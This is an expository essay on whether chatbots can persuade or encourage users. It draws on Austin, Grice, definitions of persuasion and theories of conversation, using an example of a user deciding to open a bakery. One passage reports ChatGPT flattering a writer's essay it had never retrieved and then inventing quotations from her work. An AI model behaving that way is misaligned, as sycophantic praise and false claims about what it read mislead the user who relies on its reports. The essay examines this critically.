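# Can a chatbot persuade or encourage someone? Conversation, intention and the attribution of influence to language models

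## What is being asked, and how a chatbot produces its replies

A chatbot is a language model that a company has trained to reply to users in turns, together with its instructions and interface. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People often describe the effects of chatbots with verbs they normally use for people, saying that a chatbot persuaded a voter or encouraged a user to act. Some philosophers and critics of the language used about AI object that persuading and encouraging require a speaker with intentions, and that a text generator has none. The disagreement is partly about how these systems work and partly about what the verbs mean.

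Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and open a bakery. It answers, "Your plan is strong. Go for it", and a week later she resigns. Did the chatbot persuade her or encourage her, or is it more accurate to say only that she read some text and then made up her mind?

Whether the chatbot's reply influenced Maya is a question of fact. In the broad sense, something influences a person if they would have believed, felt or acted differently without it. If Maya had already written her resignation letter and would have handed it in anyway, the reply did not influence her decision, though it may have made her calmer about it. If she would otherwise have stayed, the reply did influence her decision, but whether it "persuaded" or "encouraged" her is still in dispute. A low rent on the shop could also have changed her decision, and people do say that a low rent persuaded someone, without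 supposing that the rent addressed her or urged her to do anything. The dispute is over whether the chatbot's reply is more like the rent or more like a friend who wrote the same words.

The answer affects how to read much of the research. In a typical persuasion experiment, people state an opinion, read or chat with a model, and state their opinion again. A report that the model "persuaded" them may mean only that their answers changed. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of this work, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that definitions of persuasion and deception often rest on intention and belief, which are hard to apply to a language model. Their working definitions mostly avoid the problem, but they think the deeper question still matters for deciding who is responsible for harm. The same difficulty arises in news reports and lawsuits that accuse a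 chatbot of encouraging someone to do something dangerous. "Encouraged" may describe the chatbot's words, their effect, or a purpose behind them, and the case for blaming someone depends on which is meant.

Many people have exchanges like Maya's. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If one in ten thousand of them asked for advice on leaving a job in a given week, that would be 120,000 people.

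### From Maya's question to the reply

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which current chatbots have billions. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and at each position an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, as *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, explains. If the model gave the token a probability of one half, the error is 1 bit; if it gave one in a hundred, the error is about 6.6 bits. The algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the total error.

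The software runs the trained network on the text so far, picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Suppose the reply to Maya has reached "Your plan is strong. Go for". The network might give "it" a probability of 0.95 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply, as *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for ordinary users, describes. At the start of the reply, the probabilities would have been much more even. A different first word could have led to a paragraph about Maya's savings, and she might have received two different answers if she had asked the same question twice.

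*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the procedure formally. Let *x* be the input and *y*≤*t* the tokens produced up to step *t*. The model is called an "agent", the pair (*x*, *y*≤*t*) is the "state", and the choice of the next token is an "action". The new state is the old text with that token added. These terms don't settle whether a chatbot can persuade or encourage someone, because "agent" and "action" are names for positions in a mathematical scheme that also fits a thermostat.

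A model with only this first training continues text, and a plausible continuation of Maya's question might be three more questions from the same internet forum. Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with examples of instructions and good responses. They then use preference training, which adjusts the model to produce replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) outlines the usual arrangement. People rank a set of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on the rankings. The chatbot's model then produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the chatbot model's parameters. Over many rounds, high-scoring kinds of reply become more probable. Some developers replace part of the human rating with ratings by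 an AI that follows a written list of principles. "Prediction" is a slightly odd word for what the model does after this training, since its probabilities now reflect what raters tend to like as well as what people tend to write.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. She gave it a link to one, and the reply praised "a stunning piece" and its "unflinching emotional clarity". The system had not retrieved the essay, and it later produced fake quotations from her work. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, a tendency of chatbot output to match the user's preferences and expectations even when this makes it less accurate. Stone and Stojnić treat it as a natural side effect of preference training, because non-expert raters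 often prefer a response that convincingly supports a mistaken user over one that disappoints. A single exchange with ChatGPT as it was in mid-2025 cannot show how often this happens, but it gives a reason to ask whether "Your plan is strong" would have appeared on Maya's screen if her plan had been weak.

The company can also shape the reply without changing the model's parameters. Before Maya's question reaches the model, software puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions from the company or deployer that the user usually does not see. A careers website might write "Be brief and upbeat". A bank might write "Never recommend giving up a salary without asking about savings". The same model could well produce "Go for it" under the first instruction and a list of questions under the second. Companies may also add filters that block certain content.

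If Maya now writes "Really?", the model's input contains the system prompt, her original question, the reply and her new message, in that order, and it grows with each turn. The model therefore computes its next probabilities from text that includes "Your plan is strong. Go for it", which tends to make a follow-up that fits with that reply more likely. Earlier turns affect later ones through this text, since chatting does not ordinarily change the model's parameters. Some chatbots also have a memory store, from which software can copy notes about earlier sessions into the input, so a complaint Maya made about her manager in March might affect the advice she gets in June.

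This account describes what goes into the network, what comes out and how training adjusts the whole. It does not describe what the network computes in between, which could be very simple or very elaborate, so it does not establish, as people sometimes conclude, that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" and cannot have an aim. Fluent output does not show that a chatbot has an aim either, since training would reward fluent text whether or not there was one.

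### Three things a speaker does

In *How To Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures from 1955, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin separated three layers in any ordinary case of saying something. His example is a man who says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning, with "shoot" meaning shoot and "her" referring to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is what the man does *in* saying them, which here is urging, advising or ordering the hearer to shoot. The perlocutionary act is what he brings about *by* saying them, which here is persuading the hearer, if he succeeds.

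Suppose first that a friend had sent Maya the two sentences. At the first layer, the friend wrote that her plan was strong and told her to go ahead. At the second, in writing this, the friend advised her to open the bakery, or perhaps just cheered her on. The words alone do not always settle which it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, "Go for it" is advice from a friend, permission from a boss and possibly a loan approval from a bank manager. At the third layer, if the message made the difference, the friend got Maya to resign by writing it.

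Austin thought a judge who heard what was said should be able to decide which illocutionary act the speaker had performed, but not which perlocutionary act. The transcript of Maya's chat may show that the reply has the form of advice, but it cannot show that the reply persuaded her, because that depends on facts about Maya and what she would have done without it.

The second layer also involves effects, in a limited way. On Austin's account, a speaker has warned someone only if the audience hears the words and understands both their meaning and their force, which Austin called securing uptake. Maya may well have understood the reply as advice, which would be uptake of a kind even if the reply was not advice. In the third layer, the effects can be ones the speaker never wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) gives the example of a speaker who warns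 that the ice is thin, which may persuade one hearer to keep off and encourage another to take the risk.

When the chatbot takes the friend's place again, each layer can be disputed. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and that this is a low bar which requires no mind behind them. On the views they oppose, meaningful language needs an intention to communicate, so even the locutionary layer is in doubt. The blog post *Doing Things With Words* locates the gap in the illocutionary layer, arguing that a model's output can have the effects of a warning, although the model has no intention to warn, no commitment behind the words and no authority to issue them. The third layer can also be disputed, although it looks easiest to grant because Maya's resignation is an effect like any other. Austin counted all three layers as *acts*, and described the way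 speech causes things as "influence exerted by one person on another". He had no reason to ask whether that description fits when one party is a chatbot.

### Meaning something by it

The other idea that critics of chatbot talk rely on comes from *Meaning*, by the British philosopher Paul Grice (1957). Grice asked what it is for a person to mean something by an utterance, and began with a case that does not qualify. A man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe its owner did it. The trick works only if nobody notices what he is doing. He intends to produce a belief, and may succeed, but he has not *told* the detective anything.

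Openly showing someone something is not enough to mean something by it either. If a man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mrs. X in a compromising position with Mr. Y, Mr. X will be suspicious whether or not he sees why the man is showing it to him. He would have been just as suspicious if he had found the photograph by accident. But a drawing of the same scene gives him grounds for suspicion only if he takes the man to be informing him of something, and not just doodling. Grice therefore proposed that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. This is called a communicative intention.

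The friend's message to Maya easily fits Grice's account. The friend wants her to believe that the plan is strong and to go ahead with it, wants her to recognize this intention, and expects that recognition to matter to her. The friend says "Your plan is strong" to get her to believe something, and "Go for it" to get her to act. If the friend had sent only the first sentence, privately hoping that Maya would resign once she believed it, then on Grice's account the friend would have meant that the plan was strong, but the hope that she would resign would not have been part of the message's meaning. A friend who said nothing but left a brochure of shop leases where Maya would find it would be in the same position as the man with the handkerchief.

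For the chatbot to have meant anything in this sense, it must have intended Maya to believe or do something, and intended her to recognise that intention. This is less demanding than it may sound, because Grice did not require a conscious plan and thought explicit plans of this kind were comparatively rare. People ordinarily take a speaker to intend what the words normally convey, and use the context to settle doubtful cases. The bakery reply looks like advice by these tests. A critic will object that the tests help to work out *which* intention a speaker has only if we already know that the speaker has intentions, and whether the chatbot has any is the question in dispute.

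Grice also mentioned a case in which no speaker is present. When a traffic light turns red, it means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be strange to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by that particular change of the light. Grice still thought there seemed to be some reference to somebody's intentions. In Maya's case, the obvious candidates are the people who trained the model and wrote its system prompt. They may have intended its replies to be helpful and encouraging, but none of them intended to tell Maya to open a bakery.

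Austin allowed that words can have effects nobody intended, and Grice held that a speaker means something by an utterance only if they intend it to have an effect. These views are compatible, so the reply could have moved Maya to resign even though nobody, human or machine, meant anything by it. Whether such a reply could still have persuaded or encouraged her depends on what those verbs require.

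## What "persuade" and "encourage" require

Persuading someone requires success, while encouraging them does not. If Maya's friend says "I persuaded her to open the bakery" while Maya still thinks it a bad idea, the friend has said something false. "I encouraged her to open the bakery" can be true even if Maya shrugged and kept her job. FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the situations they describe, has separate entries for the two cases, which PreMOn reproduces online. In PreMOn's *Attempt_suasion*, a speaker expresses a wish to get somebody to act, but the other person need not act or even intend to. Its example is a Mr Smithers who "always encourages the employees to stay late and work harder". In PreMOn's *Suasion*, which covers "persuade" and "convince", the hearer has come round to what the speaker wanted.

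According to that entry, persuasion succeeds when the hearer's mind changes. Maya's friend could persuade her on Monday to resign, even if she then lost her nerve on Friday. Transitivity Net's *'V n to-inf'*, a grammar entry on the same construction, defines it as talking so that someone does something, so the action is part of the meaning. The difference hardly matters for Maya, who did resign, but it would matter for a voter who told a researcher they would vote one way and then voted another.

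The verbs also differ in whether they apply after someone has decided. A friend can encourage Maya the night before she hands in her resignation letter by steadying her nerves, but can't persuade her to resign, because she has already decided to.

### Success, intention and freedom

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, treats a definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe as representative. O'Keefe defines persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", in circumstances that leave the other person some freedom. AI researchers still start from much the same idea. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from other influence as intentional, non-coercive and conducted through symbols, usually language.

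A friend who hides Maya's car keys until her employer fires her has not persuaded her, because the friend communicated nothing. A friend who threatens to call in a loan unless she resigns has communicated, but has left her little freedom. *What is Persuasion?*, Worthington's textbook chapter on O'Keefe's account, treats a similar threat, to evict a roommate who won't lend a textbook, as a borderline case.

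McKenna adds that a persuader wants an attitude to change in a particular way, and succeeds only if it changes that way. Burtell and Woodside (2023) note in *Artificial Influence* that Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but had more success in getting the public to demand food safety standards. On McKenna's account, Sinclair changed people's minds about food but did not persuade them about it, because that was not the change he was aiming for.

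These requirements may not all be equally strict. According to Worthington, O'Keefe was describing the features of clear, uncontroversial cases and accepted that there would be grey areas around them. Worthington's examples suggest that intention is a grey area. "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense, but "I accidentally persuaded Casey to take Intercultural Communication" does, although the speaker has to add "accidentally" because listeners would otherwise assume the persuasion was intended. Success therefore seems to be part of the meaning of "persuade", while intention may only be a default assumption. If so, "the chatbot persuaded her" might mislead a reader without being false. McKenna takes the stricter view that someone who changes your attitude by accident has not persuaded you.

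It would help to know how people use "persuade" outside philosophy, but Huma, Stokoe and Sikveland (2020), in *Vocabularies of social influence*, point out that social scientists have many definitions of persuasion and little evidence about when people say "persuade" or "convince".

### Informing, nudging, manipulating and coercing

Suppose the friend tells Maya the rent on an empty shop and does not mind what she does with the figure. The friend has informed her without pushing her either way, though the information may well determine what she decides. A nudge does push people towards an option, but it works by arranging the options and leaves them all open. A careers website that lists "Start a business" first and "Stay where you are" last is nudging its visitors, even if it gives them no arguments.

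Coercion is easy to separate from persuasion in principle. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that a person could in theory resist, and coercion as influence through "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of physical harm.

There is less agreement about manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as covert influence that subverts another person's power to decide, and contrast it with persuasion. Bioethicists often separate the two as well. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes their usual scheme, in which persuasion is influence by reasons, coercion is force, and manipulation is anything in between. El-Sayed and colleagues instead treat manipulation as a type of persuasion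 that exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Jones and Bergen also count it as persuasion, partly because a person or model instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix fair argument with unfair tactics.

If a chatbot flattered Maya into resigning, it persuaded her in the wide use of the word, but in the narrow use it manipulated her instead. The two uses differ here even before anyone asks about intentions. The wide use is more practical for experiments. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. A researcher who counted only rational persuasion would have to work out whether the health benefits or the shaming got the client to the gym.

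### Persuading someone with reasons

For the narrow kind, McKenna uses a definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person, A, rationally persuades another, B, to adopt an attitude if:

1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it;
3. B adopts it because B recognizes at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of the above.

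The third condition excludes cases where someone comes to agree for a reason other than the ones offered. Suppose the friend sends Maya a page of sums about rent and flour. While checking them, she discovers that the only other bakery in the neighborhood is closing, and she resigns because of that. The friend offered reasons and brought about her decision, but those reasons were not why she resigned.

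"Your plan is strong. Go for it" does not clearly meet the second condition, because it gives a verdict without reasons. A human friend who sent Maya those two sentences, fully intending to change her mind, would not clearly have rationally persuaded her either. One could answer that a verdict is itself a reason when it comes from someone who knows about bakeries. Melchior (2024), in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, puts such cases in a separate category, persuasion via trust, in which B believes something just because A said it, as a child believes a parent.

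Now suppose the chatbot had sent the page of sums, and Maya had read it, understood it and resigned because of it. Her case would fit the first three conditions well, though it is an open question whether a chatbot can "give" reasons at all. The fourth condition would be the main difference between the chatbot and a friend who sent the same page. Mitchell and Douglas claim only that the four conditions are together *enough* for rational persuasion. They find it plausible that each is also necessary, but their argument does not depend on it. The definition alone therefore cannot show that a chatbot without intentions fails to persuade.

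### A deferential follower, and persuasion by evidence

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, a paper on persuasive AI, supports the intention requirement with an example. Someone defers so much to a political commentator that just learning the commentator's view of a tax rise is enough to make them share it. The commentator has a great deal of influence over this person, but McKenna would say the commentator had persuaded them only if they formed the view after reading something the commentator had written.

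The two versions of the story differ in more than intention, because in the first the commentator may never have communicated with the follower. A cleaner test would keep the words and remove the intention. Suppose the follower finds the commentator's private diary, reads a careful argument against the tax in it, and accepts the argument. It would be strange to say that the commentator persuaded the follower, since the commentator wasn't writing for anyone. This supports McKenna's requirement for cases where the persuader is a person. Yet it would be natural to say that the *argument*, or the diary, persuaded the follower.

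The example also shows that persuasion need not be rational persuasion. If the follower reads the commentator's newspaper column, skips the reasoning and adopts the conclusion out of loyalty, Mitchell and Douglas's third condition is not met, but Melchior would still count this as persuasion via trust.

"The evidence persuaded me" is an equally ordinary sentence, and evidence, like the low rent on Maya's shop, has no intentions. A juror who says it means it literally, so although defenders of the intention requirement could call it a figure of speech, it seems better to admit a second sense of "persuade", in which the subject is whatever changed the person's mind. Only the sense that requires intention works with "tried to", which is why we can say "her friend tried to persuade Maya and failed" but not "the evidence tried to persuade Maya".

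"Encourage" has a similar pair of uses, as in "low rates encourage borrowing", and here the difference affects what must have happened for the sentence to be true. Martin and Schäfer (2015), in *Sublexical modality in defeasible causative verbs*, study verbs that imply less when their subject is an agent than when it is a mere cause. In their example "Peter offered us a bed. But we didn't want to lie there", Peter made the offer even though nobody accepted it. When the subject of "offer" is an inanimate cause, people more readily infer that somebody took up what was offered. "Teach" follows the same pattern, since a teacher can teach students who learn nothing, but if an experience taught them something, they learned it. *Explaining the link between agentivity and non-culminating causation* mentions about fifty French and German verbs of this kind.

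"Encourage" appears to work this way too. Mr Smithers can encourage his employees to stay late even if they all go home at five, but low interest rates do not encourage borrowing if nobody borrows more than before. So if a chatbot is a speaker like Mr Smithers, "it encouraged Maya" may be true just because it urged her, whatever she did next. If it is a cause like an interest rate, the sentence is true only if the reply had some effect on her.

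### The argument that chatbots cannot persuade

*Sophistry on steroids?* also contains the main argument against saying that chatbots persuade people. In premises, it runs:

1. Persuading someone is something one does intentionally.
2. Chatbots have no intentions.
3. Therefore, chatbots do not persuade anyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false of evidence, which persuades people although it has no intentions. The premise therefore has to be about persuading in the sense in which a person does it, and the conclusion is limited to the same sense. It leaves open whether the reply influenced Maya, and whether it persuaded her in the way that a column of figures might have. A parallel argument about encouraging would replace the intention with the wish that the FrameNet entry attributes to the speaker.

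Critics raised this objection long before ChatGPT. Atkinson (2006), in *Captology*, reviewed a book by the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg on computers as persuasive technology, and complained that Fogg treated computers as agents. Atkinson wrote that computers "cannot of their own volition persuade" and only carry out their designers' intent. Atkinson proposed a new word, "compusuasion", for the ways software could change people that its designers never planned.

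McKenna considers three responses to the argument: loosen the definition of persuasion so that it need not be intentional, argue that AI systems do have intentions, or describe the AI as a persuasive technology that other people use rather than as a persuader. McKenna does not find the first two promising and adopts the third. The second response depends on what an intention is and whether anything in a language model qualifies as one. The other two depend more on how persuasion is defined.

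#### Loosening the definition

Many researchers have in effect chosen the first response. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process in which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They accept that persuasion usually requires intent, but they leave intent out of their definition because they think it is hard to know whether an AI system has any. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with the model, Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient. Google had not wanted this, and Burtell and Woodside conclude that the system "did manage to inadvertently persuade Lemoine".

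The definition has the advantage of giving us a word for what happened to Lemoine, but it is too broad. If a chatbot tells Maya that the bus leaves at 8:10 and she believes it, the chatbot has altered her beliefs, but most people would say that it had informed her rather than persuaded her. Jones and Bergen's definition is a bit narrower because it requires an appeal to the person's thinking or decision-making that the person could in principle resist, but the bus example might still meet it.

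Melchior, writing about human argument and not about AI, drops intention too. In Melchior's definition, A persuades B of something by a "verbal action" if A performs the action and B believes the thing because of it. Melchior admits that this is broader than the everyday meaning. A critic determined to deny that chatbots persuade could still object that producing text is not a verbal *action*.

El-Sayed and colleagues treat intention differently. They include the sender's intent when they describe rational persuasion between people, but omit it when they define rationally persuasive AI outputs. That definition requires only that the system generate and communicate the text in a manner "likely to convince" users, using relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Persuasiveness is then a tendency of the text, which a reply could have without convincing anyone. The definition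 therefore suits a developer who wants to test a model before releasing it, but it cannot be used to establish whether Maya changed her mind because of what she read.

Experiments often don't require even the tendency. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) scores persuasion among AI agents by outcome. One agent begins with an answer, another argues for a different one, and the persuasion succeeds if the first ends up giving the second's answer. The "persuasion rate" is the probability of that switch. This is reasonable to measure, but a high rate is no evidence against McKenna's first premise, because the measure doesn't depend on whether anything had an intention.

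#### Calling it a persuasive technology

The third response keeps the ordinary definition but attributes the intention to people instead of the AI. McKenna, following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, compares AI with radio, television and the internet, which people use, among other things, to create and spread persuasive messages. On this view, the persuader is the purveyor, whoever provides or deploys the technology in order to change minds. Mitchell and Douglas's conditions need only a small change: the purveyor uses the technology to give someone reasons, the person adopts the attitude for those reasons, and the purveyor intends this.

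Fogg (1998) proposed something similar in *Persuasive Computers*. A rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas, Fogg observes, but it doesn't persuade them to, because no intention lies behind it. If an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain, however, the rain might qualify as a persuasive tactic. In Fogg's view, a computer can likewise inherit an intention from the people who design it, from someone who gives it to another person, or from a user who wants to change their own behavior. Fogg's examples are a video game designed to teach children good health habits, an electronic organizer that a mother gives her son in the hope that he will become more organized, and a calorie counter that a dieter buys.

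This works well when someone has a definite aim. If a franchise company tells its chatbot to talk visitors into opening bakeries, the company is persuading them through the chatbot, as it might through a leaflet. If Maya had typed "Talk me into it", the intention would have been hers. But in the original case she asked an open question, and the company behind the chatbot knew nothing about her bakery.

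McKenna notes that a purveyor may not know which attitude its technology is arguing for or what reasons it is giving, but suggests that the purveyor may still intend the person to adopt some attitude based on some reasons the technology provides. That seems right when only the reasons are unknown. A campaign that tells a chatbot to argue for a carbon tax intends to win people over to the tax, even if nobody at the campaign reads the arguments.

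The suggestion is much less convincing when the attitude is unknown too. A public library also intends its readers to form some opinions for some of the reasons in its books, but nobody would say that the library persuaded a reader to become a vegetarian. The suggestion also fits badly with McKenna's own point in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* that a persuader intends to move an attitude in a particular direction. A company that intends only for Maya to form some view or other does not intend a direction. The third response therefore implies that nobody persuaded Maya or Lemoine. A defender can accept this and call both cases influence, but then the response explains how people persuade *with* chatbots and does little to explain replies that nobody planned.

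### Four senses of "it encouraged her"

Much of this disagreement comes from using one verb for several different claims. The table separates four of them, using the bakery case. This division was made up for this discussion, and none of the authors above draws it.

| Sense | What "it encouraged Maya" means | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The words, as ordinarily understood, urged her on | The transcript |
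| Effect | The text made her more likely to resign | A comparison with what she would have done without it |
| Function | The chatbot produced the text partly because such text tends to have that effect | The way developers trained and instructed the model |
| Intention | The chatbot meant to get her to resign | An account of what intending is, and evidence that the model does it |

By replying "Go for it", the chatbot encouraged Maya in the content sense, even if she had already posted her resignation letter and the reply changed nothing. A chatbot can also encourage someone in the effect sense without doing so in the content sense. If it had replied "Most people who try this regret it" and Maya had resigned to prove it wrong, the reply would have made her more likely to resign even though its content discouraged resigning.

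The function sense is the least familiar, and applying it requires identifying which effect explains the text. Suppose preference training made cheerful replies more probable because raters enjoyed reading them. Then "Go for it" appeared partly because such replies please people, and perhaps because they raise people's confidence, but not because they make people resign. If a recruitment firm had trained its chatbot on the number of users who left their jobs after a chat, the same words could appear because they tend to get people to leave. Jones and Bergen list three reasons why a model might produce text that looks persuasive: its training data contained examples, its developers rewarded persuasiveness, or it was instructed to be persuasive. The last two fit the function sense fairly directly. In the first, the model may be reproducing phrases that people chose for their effect, and it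 is debatable whether that is enough. Some accounts of manipulation without intention also rely on a similar explanation of a system's behavior.

If the central argument is sound, it rules out only the sense of "encourage" that requires intention. A critic could accept that the reply encouraged Maya in the other three senses and still think the verb a poor choice, because readers will probably take it to imply intention.

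"Persuade" fits the scheme less neatly because it includes success and so has no content sense. Anyone who says that a chatbot persuaded Maya is committed to at least one claim about her, that her mind changed because of the reply.

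## Whether an exchange with a chatbot is a conversation

O'Keefe's definition of persuasion includes communication, which suggests a shorter argument that the chatbot did not persuade Maya. If the exchange was not a real conversation, perhaps nobody was there to persuade her. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether people converse with chatbots, partly because they disagree about what a conversation is.

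Some talk between people may not qualify either. Okada notes in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (2024) that Harvey Sacks, a sociologist who helped found conversation analysis, the study of recorded talk, did not consider a lone question and answer without greetings a true conversation. Asking a stranger the time is an example. By that standard, Maya's question and the two-sentence reply would not be a conversation even if a friend had written the reply. Suppose, then, that she keeps going. She writes that she has only enough savings for four months, the chatbot replies that this makes the plan riskier and asks about the rent, and the exchange runs to twenty messages.

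### What theories of conversation require

People who talk to each other build up common ground, the theorists' term for what they can both take for granted. Common ground is more than information that both people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. If she emails them separately, both know her plans, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one message to both, her visit is common ground between them, and Fred can ask Barney "Where shall we take her?" without explaining whom he means.

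*Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true, which a person can do without believing it. For example, if Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, Bob may accept the description anyway because he can tell whom she means.

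Critics object that nobody has infinitely many beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish stop after three levels of belief. Even their version requires each person to have beliefs about what the other believes.

Saying something is not enough to add it to the common ground. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, give a recorded example in which one man asks another how much time Norman gets off. The other says "pardon", the first man repeats his question, and the other says "oh, only Friday and Monday". On Clark and Schaefer's account, the first man had only *tried* to ask his question until the other showed that he understood it. The speaker presents something and the hearer accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. Together they aim to meet a "grounding criterion", which is that both mutually believe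 the hearer has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. Clark and Schaefer compare this to a handshake. Ann can shake a stick on her own, but she can shake hands with Bob only if he does his part, which he is not doing if she moves his arm while he is unconscious.

Grice added a requirement of cooperation to his account of meaning. Speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at each stage, and hearers rely on speakers doing so to work out what they leave unsaid.

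The philosopher Robert Brandom focuses instead on responsibility. In his view, someone who asserts something commits to justifying it if challenged. If Maya's friend tells her that her plan is strong, she is entitled to ask why, and a friend who answers "No reason" has let her down. Philosophers who develop this idea often add that such a commitment requires two people. If Fred promises Wilma that he will mow the lawn and she laughs it off as a joke, she cannot hold him to it later.

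### Storms and multiplication

Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that people do converse with chatbots. The usual objection is that a chatbot only simulates conversation, much as a weather model can simulate a storm without making any rain. Denis replies that computers can perform some activities rather than only simulate them. A computer that multiplies 7 by 8 actually calculates the product, and a chess program makes real moves. So someone who says that a chatbot merely simulates conversation still has to show that conversation is more like rain than like multiplication.

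To show that it is more like multiplication, Denis lists five properties that make up conversational activity:

- someone or something addresses a partner
- what comes next is relevant in its context
- each contribution takes up earlier ones
- the two sides gradually build a shared topic
- either side can redirect the exchange

Maya's twenty messages seem to have all five. The replies address her and concern her bakery. The warning about risk responds to what she wrote about her savings, and the question about rent changes the subject from courage to money. The exchange may end with a budget that was in neither her first question nor the first reply.

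Denis does not infer from this that the chatbot is conscious, understands her or means anything by its replies. The argument is that people who require these things for a conversation confuse what the participants are with what happens between them.

The multiplication example shows only that a computer can perform *some* activities made of symbols. Others need more than the right symbols in the right order. A bride marries largely by saying "I do", but an actor who says it on stage has not married anyone. Even multiplication is not entirely clear. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) imagines a program that multiplies by looking up each answer in an enormous table. Worden uses it to argue that passing tests is a poor reason to trust a system nobody understands, but it also raises the question of whether such a program calculates or only retrieves. If people are unsure, then what a system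 is doing may depend on how it produces its output.

Denis also borrows Clark and Schaefer's idea that successive contributions build common ground, but leaves out their clause about mutual belief. That clause would require the chatbot to believe that Maya has understood what it meant, which critics deny it can do. Omitting it makes the account easier to satisfy, but also makes it a different account from Clark and Schaefer's.

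Okada writes that a system cannot have common ground or form intentions, and that the users in the study often seemed to expect it to share knowledge it lacked. Worden holds that language models have no stable representation of common ground. A defender could reply that the software feeds the transcript back into the model at every turn. Once Maya has mentioned her four months' savings, later replies will usually treat the figure as true, which is close to what Stalnaker means by accepting something. So the chatbot arguably meets condition A. BA is harder to meet because it requires beliefs about what Maya accepts.

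Experiments can test whether models coordinate with people as people do with each other. In a common task, one partner describes pictures over several rounds and the other has to pick them out. Human pairs settle on shared descriptions as they go. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text do this differently from people. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that people and models can each learn to form conventions, but not with each other. These results are evidence against the idea that chatbots build common ground as people do. The exchanges may still be conversations, since two people who keep misunderstanding each other are still having a conversation, even if it goes badly.

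Denis answers Brandom by distinguishing two kinds of reciprocity. In *interactional* reciprocity, each participant's contributions affect the other's, as when what Maya writes changes the reply and the reply changes what she writes next. In *normative* reciprocity, the participants are also responsible for what they say. Denis attributes only the interactional kind to exchanges with chatbots. Suppose a researcher asks for a source and the chatbot cites an article that does not exist. The researcher checks, objects and gets a corrected answer. Denis considers this a genuine conversation, with a request, a response, an objection and a revision, although the chatbot is not responsible for the false reference in the way a colleague would be.

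### Hinting to a chatbot

A puzzle about hints shows how much the standard theories depend on belief. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, imagines leaving a long, dull film and, when a friend asks about it, saying "I was delighted when the credits started rolling." The friend understands that Connolly disliked the film, although the sentence does not say so. Grice called this conversational implicature. In Connolly's summary, a speaker implicates something if three conditions hold:

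1. There is a presumption that the speaker is being cooperative.
2. To keep up that presumption, one has to suppose that the speaker believes the unstated thing.
3. The speaker believes or knows that the hearer can work this out.

In June 2023 Connolly tried the remark on a version of Anthropic's Claude whose first message was a question about the film *The Tree of Life*. It responded as a friend would, as if the remark were a bad review. But Connolly argues that presuming and supposing are kinds of belief, and that the design of chatbots gives no good reason to think they have beliefs. If they have none, the first two conditions fail, so Connolly did not implicate anything, despite being human and having an opinion of the film.

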